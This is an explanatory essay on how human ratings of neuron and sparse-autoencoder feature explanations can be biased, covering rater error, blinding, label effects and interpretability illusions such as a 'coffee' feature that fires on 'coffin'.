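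Some ratings ask a factual question, such as whether an image contains the concept in a neuron's description. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, measured how often crowd workers get such questions wrong. They chose five neurons with clear concepts, such as "lizard", and had nine Mechanical Turk workers label each of 300 images. The workers' answers differed from the dataset's labels about 13% of the time. This only approximates their error rate, because some of the dataset's labels may be wrong.

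When a concept is rare, a 13% error rate can make most "yes" answers wrong. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 images contain a lizard. Workers correctly answer "yes" for 87 of these, but they also wrongly answer "yes" for 13% of the other 9,900 images, or 1,287. Only 87 of the 1,374 "yes" answers are correct, so an image with a single "yes" has about a 6% chance of containing a lizard.

More raters help if they make their mistakes independently. Bayes' rule gives the probability after several answers:

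P(present | answers) = 0.01 × P(answers | present) / [0.01 × P(answers | present) + 0.99 × P(answers | absent)]

For three "yes" answers out of three, P(answers | present) is 0.87³ and P(answers | absent) is 0.13³, and the result is about 75%.

| Answers | Chance that the concept is present |
|---|---|
| One "yes" | 6% |
| Two "yes" out of two | 31% |
| Two "yes" out of three | 6% |
| Three "yes" out of three | 75% |

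Two "yes" ratings out of three are no stronger evidence than one "yes" on its own, because the "no" cancels out the other "yes". A majority vote would still record the concept as present, and would be wrong in about 94% of such cases.

The problem is much smaller when raters see only a neuron's top-activating examples, because the concept is common among them. If half of the images contain it, a single "yes" is right 87% of the time. The problem becomes serious when researchers also test a description on ordinary images.

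Oikarinen and colleagues deal with it by combining the answers with Bayes' rule instead of a majority vote. One version of their method takes each image's starting probability from SigLIP, a model that estimates how well an image matches a text. This version was about as accurate as the other ways of combining answers, at about a fifth of the cost. However, its results depend partly on SigLIP's estimates, and the rule still assumes that raters' mistakes are independent. If one worker misjudges a photograph of a newt, the next probably will too, and three "yes" answers will then imply a probability below 75%.

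Lack of knowledge can also distort a comparison between methods. If a neuron fires at full strength in the 1% of images that show a certain species and not at all in the rest, the species name is a perfect description. But if a single worker labels each image with a 13% error rate, the correlation between the labels and the neuron's activity is only 0.21. For an equally rare concept that workers recognize more easily, with an error rate of 5%, a perfect description gets a correlation of 0.38.

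The second description scores almost twice as high because the workers know more about its subject. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that crowdsourcing may favour simple descriptions and that specialized ones may need expert raters. Having the same workers judge both methods cancels out a rater's general leniency but not this effect, because it depends on the kind of description each method produces.

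### Experts who trust their tools too much

Knowledge of machine learning doesn't make people reliably sceptical of explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists who used two popular tools that chart how much each piece of information, such as a person's age or education, contributes to a model's prediction.

The researchers first watched 11 data scientists explore a model that predicted from census data whether someone had a high income. They had planted errors in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the charts at that age. Only four of the 11 noticed a problem with the spike. One participant said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

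On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six issues that the researchers had built into the exercise. But they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0. Some trusted the tools because so many other people use them, and one reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

A survey of 197 data scientists then tested whether such confidence depends on what the explanation contains. About half saw the real charts, and the rest saw charts whose labels the researchers had rearranged to make the least important information look the most important. The two groups were about equally confident that the explanations were reasonable. People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident in the model, so they had apparently noticed something odd but blamed the model instead of the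 explanation. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model as ready for use.

This result is a strong reason to be cautious about ratings, because asking whether an explanation was reasonable did not distinguish a real explanation from a scrambled one. Kaur and colleagues saw less of this uncritical acceptance among the more experienced data scientists, which suggests that expertise helps somewhat. Their study had no lay participants, so it can't show whether data scientists are more or less trusting than other people. Most of the participants used these tools rather than developing them, and a researcher who develops explanation methods might have suspected the chart sooner.

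*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared people with and without a background in AI. According to VentureBeat's *Even experts are too quick to rely on AI explanations, study finds* (2021), participants imagined being stuck under a dome on another planet and depending on supplies from a remote depot. They judged robots that explained their actions in different ways, including one that used numbers.

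Both groups trusted the numbers more than they should have, but for different reasons. People with an AI background thought the numbers could help them diagnose a fault, even when their meaning was unclear. People without an AI background tended to see the numbers as a sign of intelligence. In *Explainable AI*, Lahaye (2024) quotes one of them as saying of the robot, "because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent".

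Experts and laypeople may both give an explanation 4 out of 5 while reacting to different things, and an average rating would hide this difference. One group's rating therefore doesn't necessarily confirm the other's, and it's possible that neither group understood the explanation. This could easily happen with SAE features, because raters often see activation values or shaded text beside the examples. An engineer may value the activation values because they look useful for debugging, while a layperson may just find them impressive.

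*Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) had already reported signs that people with technical knowledge of computing differ from others in how understandable they find the same explanations and how much confidence they have in them. Ehsan and colleagues say the result is a gap between how developers expect people to read an explanation and how people actually read it. Developers who rate their own explanations can't discover this gap, because they already know what the explanations are supposed to mean.

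### Expert in what?

These studies use the word "expert" for people with different kinds of knowledge. An expert might understand how neural networks work, the subject that a feature is about, or the interpretability method that produced the explanation. Each kind of knowledge could affect ratings differently, so a finding that "experts are stricter" isn't very informative unless the study specifies what its experts know.

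Knowledge of machine learning helps raters interpret the display. Raters with this knowledge understand how little the top examples reveal about weaker activations, and may rate a neat explanation lower for that reason. But despite having this kind of knowledge, the data scientists in Kaur's study accepted scrambled charts, and the researchers from the ARENA channel overlooked grammar.

A rater's knowledge of the subject determines which patterns they can see. Suppose a feature fires only on polite verb endings in Korean. Someone who can't read Korean will probably call it "Korean text" and may give it a high score for clarity. A Korean speaker would find a narrower and better explanation. If a feature mixed several unrelated verb endings, the Korean speaker would probably score it lower than the person who saw only "Korean text". So subject experts can be more generous or stricter than laypeople,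 depending on the feature.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) argues that researchers should state whom their explanations are for. A radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on medically relevant signs, while a developer needs to find out why a model fails. The paper also describes how researchers measure whether each audience can understand an explanation. For specialists, some benchmarks check whether the explanation matches established concepts in their field, such as a scoring system for organ failure. For laypeople, researchers often measure plausibility, meaning whether the explanation seems coherent and reasonable.

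A low plausibility score from laypeople would be weak evidence against an explanation meant for radiologists. Even a high score from radiologists would show only that the explanation makes sense to them. As Orgad and colleagues point out, whether people can understand an explanation is a separate question from whether it accurately describes the model.

Knowledge of the method is the hardest kind of knowledge to separate from bias. Someone who has trained many SAEs knows the usual ways a feature can look cleaner than it is, but may also want SAEs to succeed. Fingerprint examiners can call a comparison inconclusive, but few rating scales give raters that option.

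Researchers could partly separate the effects of knowledge and hope on ratings by recruiting raters who understand SAEs well but work on a rival method. If these raters score SAE features about as highly as SAE developers do, the developers' hopes probably have little effect. If they score the same features much lower, the difference can't be due to a lack of knowledge, although they may be biased in the opposite direction.

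## Are interpretability ratings done blind, and does it matter?

Researchers studying neurons and SAE features have mostly hidden which method produced each item, a simpler precaution than recruiting rivals. They often then rate the items themselves.

Five studies from 2022 to 2024 set the pattern for interpretability ratings, using language models that are now several generations old. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, redesigned part of a language model to make its neurons easier to interpret. Bricken and colleagues (2023) compared the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with neurons. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) introduced Gated SAEs, and *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting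 Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on attention layers, which move information between the words of a text.

| Study | Raters | Items | Hidden from raters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | Three authors | 660 neurons | Which model a neuron came from | About 35% interpretable in ordinary models, 60% in most redesigned ones |
| Bricken and colleagues | One author | 162 features and neurons | Whether an item was a feature or a neuron | Median score of 12 out of 14 for features, 0 for neurons |
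| Rajamanoharan and colleagues (Gated) | 5 experts for one language model, 7 for another | 342 features | Type of SAE, layer and usually site | Gated ahead by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 2 |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues (JumpReLU) | 5 people | 405 features | Type of SAE | Similar scores for three types |
| Kissane and colleagues | Two authors, jointly | 420 features | Nothing, as there was only one method | 60% to 97% interpretable, depending on the layer |

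### Large differences

Elhage and colleagues replaced the function that determines how strongly each neuron fires with one called SoLU, which makes strongly active neurons suppress weakly active ones. For example, inputs of 4, 1, 4 and 1 become roughly 2, 0, 2 and 0. The team hoped this would lead the model to represent a concept with one neuron instead of many.

The raters spent one or two minutes on each neuron. They looked at about 20 snippets of text with red shading where the neuron fired, and marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. For each of five model sizes, they judged 60 neurons from the ordinary model and 60 from the SoLU model. Because the SoLU models also had an extra rescaling step, the raters judged 60 more neurons from a model with this step but not SoLU. That model scored about halfway between the other two, so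 SoLU itself probably doesn't account for all of the improvement.

In the four smaller model sizes, the gap between SoLU and ordinary neurons was about 25 percentage points. With 240 neurons of each kind, the 95% interval runs from roughly 16 to 34 points. In the largest model, with 64 layers, 42% of SoLU neurons and 33% of ordinary neurons seemed interpretable. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about −8 to 26 points, so there may have been no gain.

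Suppose the raters had known which model each neuron came from, and that this had biased them by 0.23 standard deviations, the average for rating scales in medical trials. If the clarity of neurons follows a bell curve and raters say "interpretable" above a fixed point on it, the bias would raise 35% to about 44%, well short of 60%. In the largest model, which has 64 layers, it would raise 33% to about 42%, enough to account for the entire gap. Nobody knows whether the medical figure applies to neurons, but a bias of this size would matter far more for the 64-layer result than for the others.

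All three raters found about 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable, but one found only about 20% of ordinary neurons interpretable, compared with about 40% for the other two. The measured benefit of SoLU was therefore twice as large for that rater. When the team compared notes after unblinding the data, the stricter rater seemed less willing to ignore weak activations. This strictness didn't cancel out of the comparison, because it affected mainly the ordinary neurons.

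That rater's standard may also have weakened the blinding. SoLU suppresses weak activations, which could leave less pale shading in the snippets, and an author who knew this might have guessed which model a neuron came from.

Elhage and colleagues later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about their measure. A neuron's top examples are a poor guide to its weaker activations once researchers optimize the model to make strong activations look clean. SoLU may have made strong activations look clean while hiding other concepts in weaker ones. Raters could be blind and honest and still favour SoLU, because they are asked to judge the top examples.

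Bricken and colleagues responded to this weakness by showing examples from the whole range of activation strengths. Adam Jermyn, a co-author who had helped write the scoring rubric, scored 412 intervals from this range without knowing whether each came from a feature or a neuron. The median neuron got 0 because he couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

It is hard to keep a rater blind when the difference is this large. If Jermyn saw incoherent text, he could reasonably guess that it came from a neuron. Doctors have the same problem when a drug works so well that they can tell who is taking it. Because the guess comes from a real difference, it can't explain the whole difference, but it can exaggerate it. For instance, a rater who thinks he is looking at a neuron may give up sooner. With only one rater, we can't estimate how much this happened.

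Even so, bias is very unlikely to explain a gap of 12 points out of 14. Features also scored higher than neurons on an automated test, in which a language model read an explanation of each feature or neuron and predicted which words it makes more likely. The model was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

Templeton and colleagues inspected by hand 50 random neurons and 50 random features from a much larger model, and found the neurons significantly less interpretable. They describe this inspection in one sentence and don't mention blinding. The lack of detail matters less than it would if the results had been closer, since they also compared larger random samples and again found a clear advantage for features.

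### Close contests between SAEs

A standard SAE uses the same calculation to determine whether a feature is active and how strongly. The training penalty on activity makes it underestimate the strength. A Gated SAE separates the two calculations, so it can reconstruct the original activations more accurately. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also wanted to know whether people could still interpret its features.

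Each rater judged features from both Gated and standard SAEs at every combination of layer and site (the part of the layer whose activations the SAE reconstructs). Raters saw the features in random order and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each was interpretable. The team scored these answers as 2, 1 and 0, and compared features with the same rater, layer and site so that a rater's general leniency would not affect the comparison. The Gated features scored 0.13 points higher on average, with a 90% interval from 0 to 0.26 and a p-value of .060 in a one-sided test. The team concluded that the Gated features were at least comparable to the standard ones.

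A small bias could have changed this result. The published interval allows a rough estimate of how much individual answers vary. Half its width is 0.13, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.079. With 171 pairs of features, the standard deviation of the difference within a pair is

0.079 × √171 ≈ 1.03

If the two answers in a pair vary independently, a single answer has a standard deviation of

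1.03 / √2 ≈ 0.73

A fifth of this is 0.15 points, slightly more than the whole Gated advantage. Coles and colleagues found an average shift of about this size when they pooled experiments in which participants heard a hypothesis. If raters had known which method was new, they could have created the lead by favouring it, or halved a real lead by overcorrecting to avoid favouring it.

The blinding wasn't quite complete. Because of a debugging problem, the raters scored the attention SAEs for one model separately, so they knew which site these features came from. Knowing the site didn't reveal which features were Gated, and the team only compared features from the same site. The problem could have distorted a comparison between attention features and others, but it probably had little effect on the main result.

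A more serious possibility is that experts recognized the type of SAE from the display. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that standard SAEs tend to have many weakly active features because they lack a threshold. If the display showed how often a feature fires at each strength, as such displays often do, an expert who had trained both types might have noticed the difference.

Raters in the JumpReLU study probably had a harder time recognizing which type of SAE a feature came from, because all three types compared remove weak activations. A JumpReLU SAE sets every activation below a learned threshold to zero, while a TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of the strongest activations. The third type, the Gated SAE, is mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE in its shared-weight version, though the two are trained differently.

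Each of the five raters judged one feature from each of 81 SAEs, which gives 135 ratings for each of the three types of SAE. The types received similar scores. If about 60% of the answers for each type were "yes", the 95% margin of error for the difference between two types would be about 12 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of 5 or even 10 points.

Both papers are mainly about better reconstruction, so the ratings only had to show that the improvement didn't make features harder to interpret. Careless rating favours that conclusion, because if the raters had answered at random, all the SAEs would have looked equally interpretable. Blinding stops raters from favouring one method, but it doesn't make them attentive enough to notice when the new one is worse.

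### One method and no comparison

Kissane and colleagues evaluated only one method, so they had no method labels to hide from raters. They drew 30 random features from each of 14 SAEs and reported how many they could interpret. In GPT-2 Small, they could interpret an average of 80% of the sampled features across the twelve layers.

Here the raters' leniency directly affects the result. The paper gives a 95% interval of 41% to 77% for the layer with the lowest score, and 83% to nearly 100% for some of the highest. For the whole model, with 360 features, the margin would be only about 4 points either way. These intervals account for chance in which features were sampled, but not for the possibility that another pair of raters would have been stricter. In the SoLU study, one strict rater was enough to halve the percentage for ordinary neurons.

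The two authors "collectively inspected" the features, which could mean that they discussed each one or divided them up. If they discussed them, the more confident author could have persuaded the other to see a pattern. If they divided them up, each feature got only one opinion. Either way, the published results contain one verdict per feature, so nobody can calculate how often they would have agreed independently.

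Kissane and colleagues acknowledge these risks. They expected some false positives, where they were overconfident about a feature that responds to several things, and some false negatives, where they missed an abstract pattern. They also set a fairly high bar, requiring, for example, a clear pattern in all 20 top examples and in the weaker ones. This is stricter than the 80% rule for SoLU neurons, so the percentages from the two studies aren't directly comparable. We don't know whether overconfidence or missed patterns had more effect on their 80% figure.

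### Human raters since 2025

More recent SAE papers often leave the main ratings to a language model and use people to check it. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, hides the type of SAE from its language-model judges. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and human annotators gave similar scores to 100 features. But all 100 came from RouteSAE, the paper's new method, so the check can't show whether people and GPT-4o would also agree about the older SAEs that RouteSAE beat.

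*ScopeSAE* (2026) also uses GPT-4o to produce its scores and people to validate them. It randomly samples 100 features per method from those that pass filters for activation strength and the number of contexts in which they fire. The score therefore describes only the features that pass, which could be a larger share of one SAE's features than of another's. Hiding the method's name from the judge wouldn't correct for this.

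*C²R* (2026) recruited three human raters from a university, with high-school-level English. They repeated the language model's task on 30 features from a standard SAE and a modified version, each making 450 predictions about when the features would activate. The raters were less likely than the paper's authors to care which SAE scored better.

Some newer studies also keep raters from influencing each other. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers with experience of SAEs judged how plausible the explanations of 40 features were. Neither saw the other's ratings or the scores from the automated system under test. They agreed on whether the explanation passed for 37 of the 40 features, and their kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.83. This agreement was much higher than that among the nine raters in Chouman's study, and it could not have been measured if the two had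 rated together. But both researchers judged explanations from the same system, so a shared bias toward plausible-sounding text would have raised both sets of ratings.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) avoids that problem with a prediction task. Three annotators read an explanation of a feature and chose which of two similar texts activates it. The researchers hid the method names, feature numbers and correct answers. With explanations from the new method, the annotators averaged 43.67 correct answers out of 50, the best result of any method tested.

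A clever design for plain ratings comes from *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which tested 100 concepts from a model built to be interpretable. Annotators first saw a list of words that were unusually common when a concept was present. The researchers ranked each word by its lift:

lift = probability of the word when the concept is present / probability of the word overall

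A word has a lift of 20 if it makes up 2% of the text when a concept is present and 0.1% of text overall. The annotators named the concept from this list alone, without seeing the name a language model had given it.

In the next phase, eight annotators rated five possible names for each list. One came from the language model, two came from people in the first phase, and two were distractors that belonged to similar concepts. A lenient rater will also approve of the distractors, so researchers can measure leniency instead of mistaking it for quality, which Kissane and colleagues had no way to do.

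As a different check on their ratings of EnergyDPS, Zhou and colleagues measured how similar the raters' written descriptions of each set of images were, and found that descriptions of EnergyDPS images varied the least. Raters who want a method to win can raise its scores but can't easily make their descriptions match those of people they haven't spoken to. However, the measure gave more weight to descriptions from raters who had scored the images as clear, so it isn't independent of the scores.

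### What a blind rater can still guess

People can sometimes tell where an unlabeled explanation came from. In *Minimalistic Explanations* (2019), participants judged whether a person or an algorithm had produced an explanation of an image classifier's decision. They were right 57% of the time when they saw one explanation, not much better than guessing, and 83% of the time when they saw both kinds side by side with the original image. Only 15 people returned the questionnaire, and practice may have contributed to the improvement, but it is large enough to suggest that side-by-side displays make it harder to keep raters blind.

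The participants also trusted the handmade explanations more, averaging 3.83 against 2.99. This may be because the handmade explanations were better, not because participants guessed the source. Recognition and quality are hard to separate because people often recognize a method by the features that make it good or bad.

Recognizing a method by its labels biases ratings most when the rater has something to gain. The crowdworkers in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* saw labels from four methods side by side, and probably noticed that some were more detailed than others. They rated the new method above 4.1 on average for both networks, while the runner-up got 3.67 and 3.52. But crowdworkers don't know whose method they are looking at and have no reason to favor it, whereas an author may recognize a colleague's work and want it to do well.

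Blinding also doesn't remove expectations that raters have about all the items. The raters who compared Gated and standard SAEs didn't know which type each feature came from, but they knew they were rating SAE features, and people who choose to work on SAEs generally expect the features to be meaningful. This expectation could raise both types' scores equally. The comparison between the types would then still be valid, but a claim that most features are interpretable would be too optimistic.

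Leavitt (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argues that the field relies too heavily on intuition, and that this has already led to illusory progress in some cases. He recommends using intuition to form hypotheses and then running tests that could disprove them. A blind rating is only a partial test of this sort, because it can disprove a researcher's claim about which method looks clearer, but not the assumption that looking clear is useful.

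### Would a label change the score?

Researchers could test directly whether blinding matters by having three groups of people rate the same features, with one group shown the true method names, one shown false names and one shown no names. Any systematic difference between the groups' ratings would be a label effect, a change caused only by what raters are told about an item's origin.

No one appears to have published such an experiment on neurons or SAE features, so the size of the label effect on interpretability ratings is unknown and could be zero. Similar experiments on other things have had mixed results.

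*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) comes close to testing whether blinding matters. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 and then read a message about it. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some that a person did, and some were told nothing about its source. The AI label did not make the messages less persuasive. But a policy argument gives readers plenty of content to judge, and a label may have more influence on someone looking at an ambiguous feature.

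Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, tested whether people benefit from an AI system that doesn't exist. In their first experiment, 369 people solved word puzzles online. One group was told that an AI system would adjust the difficulty by watching them through their webcam, another that it would respond to their mistakes, and a third that they would get no help. None of the groups got any help. Both descriptions of the AI raised people's expectations, but they had no significant effect on the error rate.

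In a second experiment, 100 people did the puzzles both with and without the supposed webcam system. They rated their performance higher when they thought the AI was helping, but again their error rate didn't change significantly. If interpretability works the same way, the name of a promising method would raise clarity ratings more than scores on a prediction task.

Kosch and colleagues also describe an experiment by Paepcke and Takayama that is closer to rating a feature. Two groups used the same robot interface, but one was told that it had many functions and the other that it had few. People preferred the robot described as having more. Only the description differed, as it would if researchers attached two different method names to the same SAE feature.

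People don't always believe the description they get. In *AI enhances our performance*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) asked 64 participants to say which of two letters had flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. The researchers told about half the participants that an AI system would improve their performance, and told the others that it would make them perform worse, increase their stress and be unreliable. There was no AI system in either case.

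Both groups expected to do better with the AI switched on. They also did somewhat better on average when they thought it was on, apparently because they took in information faster. An online study with 95 people confirmed that the negative description didn't lower the high expectations participants already had of AI.

This complicates the ideal label experiment. If SAE researchers are already convinced that features are meaningful, changing the label might not affect their scores even though their conviction does, and the experiment would appear to show no bias. The small improvement in performance also makes it more plausible that people in a prediction task concentrate harder on a method they favour.

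Labels can lower ratings too. Kloft and colleagues cite a study in which people liked AI-generated art less when it was labeled as AI-made than when it was labeled as human-made. Interpretability researchers therefore can't assume that a label such as "written by a language model" would raise an explanation's ratings. It might impress some raters and put off others, and the average could hide both reactions.

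Other experiments vary the content of an explanation instead of its label. In 1978, Ellen Langer and colleagues found that people waiting at a photocopier were more willing to let a stranger go first if the stranger gave a reason, even one as empty as "because I have to make copies". *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), by Malin Eiband and colleagues, tested a similar idea with a program that recommends food. Participants saw recommendations with no explanation, an explanation that contained no information, or a real one. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. With only 30 people in three groups, the study could have missed a fairly large difference, but its result is consistent with Kaur's survey, in which data scientists found scrambled charts reasonable.

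Raters' attention probably matters here. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) describes earlier work in which explanation quality did matter once the stakes were slightly higher, perhaps because people started to pay attention. A crowdworker who has already rated dozens of features has little at stake and may give a 4 to anything that looks like an explanation, while author-raters are at least likely to read it.

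The same paper reports that some participants missed the warning labels they were shown, and that others may have remembered labels that weren't there. If a label experiment on SAE features found no effect, the researchers would need to know whether the raters had read the labels.

### The case for author-raters

Researchers who rate their own results know how to read the display, and they can recognize patterns that strangers would miss. Elhage and colleagues found a neuron that seems to help their model keep track of columns in tables drawn with text characters. A layperson who saw the snippets might see only dashes and spaces, and call the neuron uninterpretable. Kissane and colleagues expected to miss some abstract features in their own SAEs, and people with less experience would presumably miss more.

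*DECODE* (2026) makes a similar case for experts. It argues that diagnosing what went wrong when an automated system explained SAE features requires too much specialist knowledge for an ordinary controlled study, so it relied on close work with three interpretability researchers instead.

This is a good argument for using experts, but a weaker one for using authors. The three experts had one to three years of interpretability experience and got a 30-minute tutorial on the necessary background. If half an hour is enough to prepare them for a fairly difficult diagnostic task, a team could prepare researchers from another laboratory to answer "yes", "maybe" or "no".

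Simple rating scales also fail to capture much of what an author knows. Another of the SoLU neurons fires on numbers only when they count people. An expert might work this out, while a layperson would probably write "numbers". Both would mark the neuron as interpretable, because both descriptions fit at least 80% of its strongest firings, so the score wouldn't reflect the expert's better understanding.

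Cost is a more practical defence of using authors as raters, since they are available and don't need to be paid per feature. But outside raters can be cheaper than they seem. *Beyond Top Activations* reduced the estimated cost of a large crowdsourced comparison from $108,000 to $720, about thirtyfold by choosing the most informative images to show people and another fivefold or so by combining their answers more efficiently. These methods work best for factual questions, such as whether a picture contains a lizard, and wouldn't help crowdworkers recognize a feature for columns in a text table.

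These studies also report findings that didn't suit their authors, including the weak result for the largest SoLU model and the authors' later doubts about the measure itself. That is a reason to trust their honesty, but it is less reassuring about observer bias, which honest people can have without noticing. An author who rates blind can reasonably judge whether SAE features are clearer than neurons, because the gap is enormous. Independent experts would be worth the extra effort for a difference of 0.13 points between two SAEs, or for a claim that 80% of features are interpretable.

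## How does a prior hypothesis make a meaningless feature look meaningful?

Blinding hides which method produced a feature, but the rater still sees the feature's examples. The first few are enough to suggest a hypothesis, which can then affect how the rater reads the rest. This is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and accept evidence that fits what one already believes, and paid outside raters can have it as easily as authors.

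### From a few snippets to a label

Suppose a rater opens a list of twenty top-activating examples. The first three mention a coffee shop, coffee beans and a cup of coffee, and the rater already has a label in mind. The shading falls on "coffee" again in the fourth example, but in the ninth it falls on "coffers", in a sentence about a city's budget. Someone without a label might ask what this word has in common with the others, but a rater who has settled on "references to coffee" will more likely treat it as noise, since the previous eight examples fit. After twenty examples the rater is much more confident than after three, although all twenty came from the same narrow selection.

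*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes a feature very like this among the SAE features of Llama 3.1, an open language model made by Meta. The feature was labeled "references to coffee" but fired on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". Given a sentence about a funeral at which five people "lowered the", the normal model went on to write about a coffin. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model used words such as "casket" instead. Another feature, supposedly for exposure to hazards or influential experiences, also fired on text about a photographer getting the right exposure for a sunset.

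A language model wrote these labels, so they are only indirect evidence about people. Ronge and colleagues also found features whose labels fitted well, including one for regret and sadness and one for lists. They picked their examples to show that failures are easy to find, so we can't use them to estimate how common failures are.

### What the top examples leave out

A label is too narrow if the feature also fires on inputs that the label leaves out, and too broad if the label covers inputs on which the feature doesn't fire.

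Top-activating examples rarely show that a label is too narrow, because they leave out weaker activations, such as those on "coffin". Bricken and colleagues sampled from the whole range of activation strengths, which can include these weaker activations.

A list of activating examples cannot show that a label is too broad, even if the list is long and includes weak activations. The evidence would be inputs that fit the label but did not activate the feature, and the list leaves those out. Ronge and colleagues had a second coffee feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms". It fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, but not on "portafilter", "ristretto" or "crema". They could see this gap only because they had written a passage about a café and checked every word in it.

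Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for such gaps systematically in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on texts similar to its activating examples. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 activating snippets without a label and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity score was the share of new texts on which it fired.

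In an SAE with about a million features, 1,347 of the tested features had automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 (2%) on no more than a fifth, so most of the high-scoring features passed this fairly lenient test. Chance also explains some of the failures. A feature that fires on 70% of similar texts overall would still fire on five or fewer of ten texts about 15% of the time. It would fire on two or fewer only about once in 600 tries, so the 23 worst cases are harder to attribute to chance.

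The low scores could also have meant that the language model wrote poor imitations. To check, Tian and colleagues had annotators compare single texts with a feature's activating examples, without telling them where each text came from. The annotators rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. They also rated all 16 texts written for unrelated features as unrelated or only weakly related, so they were evidently paying attention.

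The concept these people saw was present in the examples, but the feature did not activate on new texts that fitted it. Even a very careful rater would have given such a feature a high score. The drop in accuracy that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found with less extreme photographs may partly have the same cause, because participants had learned only what the extremes looked like. Scoring a description over all inputs, as *Beyond Top Activations* proposes, can reveal both kinds of error.

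### One neuron, several concepts

The dataset the examples come from can also determine which label looks right. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues studied an older Google language model. The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 suggested song titles in one dataset, events with dates in another, and neither in others. A rater who saw only the first dataset could have labeled the neuron with confidence, and none of the examples would have contradicted the label.

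Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to common datasets covering only narrow slices of English. To picture how these could combine, we can treat each sentence as a point in space, with similar sentences close together. The points farthest out in any given direction will often belong to one group of similar sentences, such as song titles. In a dataset without song titles, another group will lie farthest out in that direction, and the same neuron will appear to stand for something else.

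This account predicts that a random direction should look about as meaningful as a neuron. The researchers tested this by annotating sets of sentences themselves, without knowing whether each set contained top-activating or random sentences.

| What the annotators saw | Sets in which both found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% |
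| Random sentences | 14% |

Here the illusion affected people who were working blind. They found far fewer patterns in the random sentences than in the top sentences, so most of the patterns in the top sentences were probably real similarities. But these similarities don't show that the model uses a neuron to represent a concept, because a direction made of random numbers passes the same test just as often.

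The 80% figure may reflect the question asked as much as the neurons themselves. The neurons that Bricken and colleagues tested had a median score of 0 out of 14, but the two studies used different models and different tests. Bricken's annotator also saw weaker examples and had to judge how well one interpretation fitted them all, which is harder than finding some pattern among the top sentences.

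The 14% is less surprising than it looks, because people accept exceptions. Suppose a rater has 100 loose concepts in mind, such as "mentions a place" or "has a negative tone", and each fits 30% of all sentences independently of the others. The chance that at least one concept fits all ten sentences in a random set is about 0.06%. If the rater accepts eight out of ten, the chance rises to about 15%, and with seven out of ten it is about 65%. These numbers are invented, so the closeness of 15% to the real figure isn't evidence for this explanation. With twenty sentences and the same 80% rule, the chance falls back to about 0.06%. Longer lists therefore protect well against patterns that arise by chance, but they don't help with song titles, because a longer list from the same dataset would contain more of them.

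The annotators also differed widely in how readily they saw patterns, much as the SoLU raters did.

### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

Researchers can also randomize the network itself. Any explanation that survives this can't depend on what the network has learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this test to saliency maps, the heatmaps that researchers use to explain an image classifier's decisions. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the maps. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially, while those from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method that produces attractive maps, hardly changed. With two other methods, the signs of the maps' values changed almost at once, but a person could still make out the pictured bird in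 the maps after several blocks of layers had been randomized.

The arithmetic of one of these methods, gradient times input, explains why the picture survives:

value at a pixel = brightness of the pixel × sensitivity of the network to it

In an image of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels have a brightness of zero, so their values are zero in any network's map and only the digit can light up. The map's digit shape therefore comes from the image, but a viewer may think it shows that the network is looking at the digit.

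In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorized more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. The Guided Backpropagation map still marked most of the digit.

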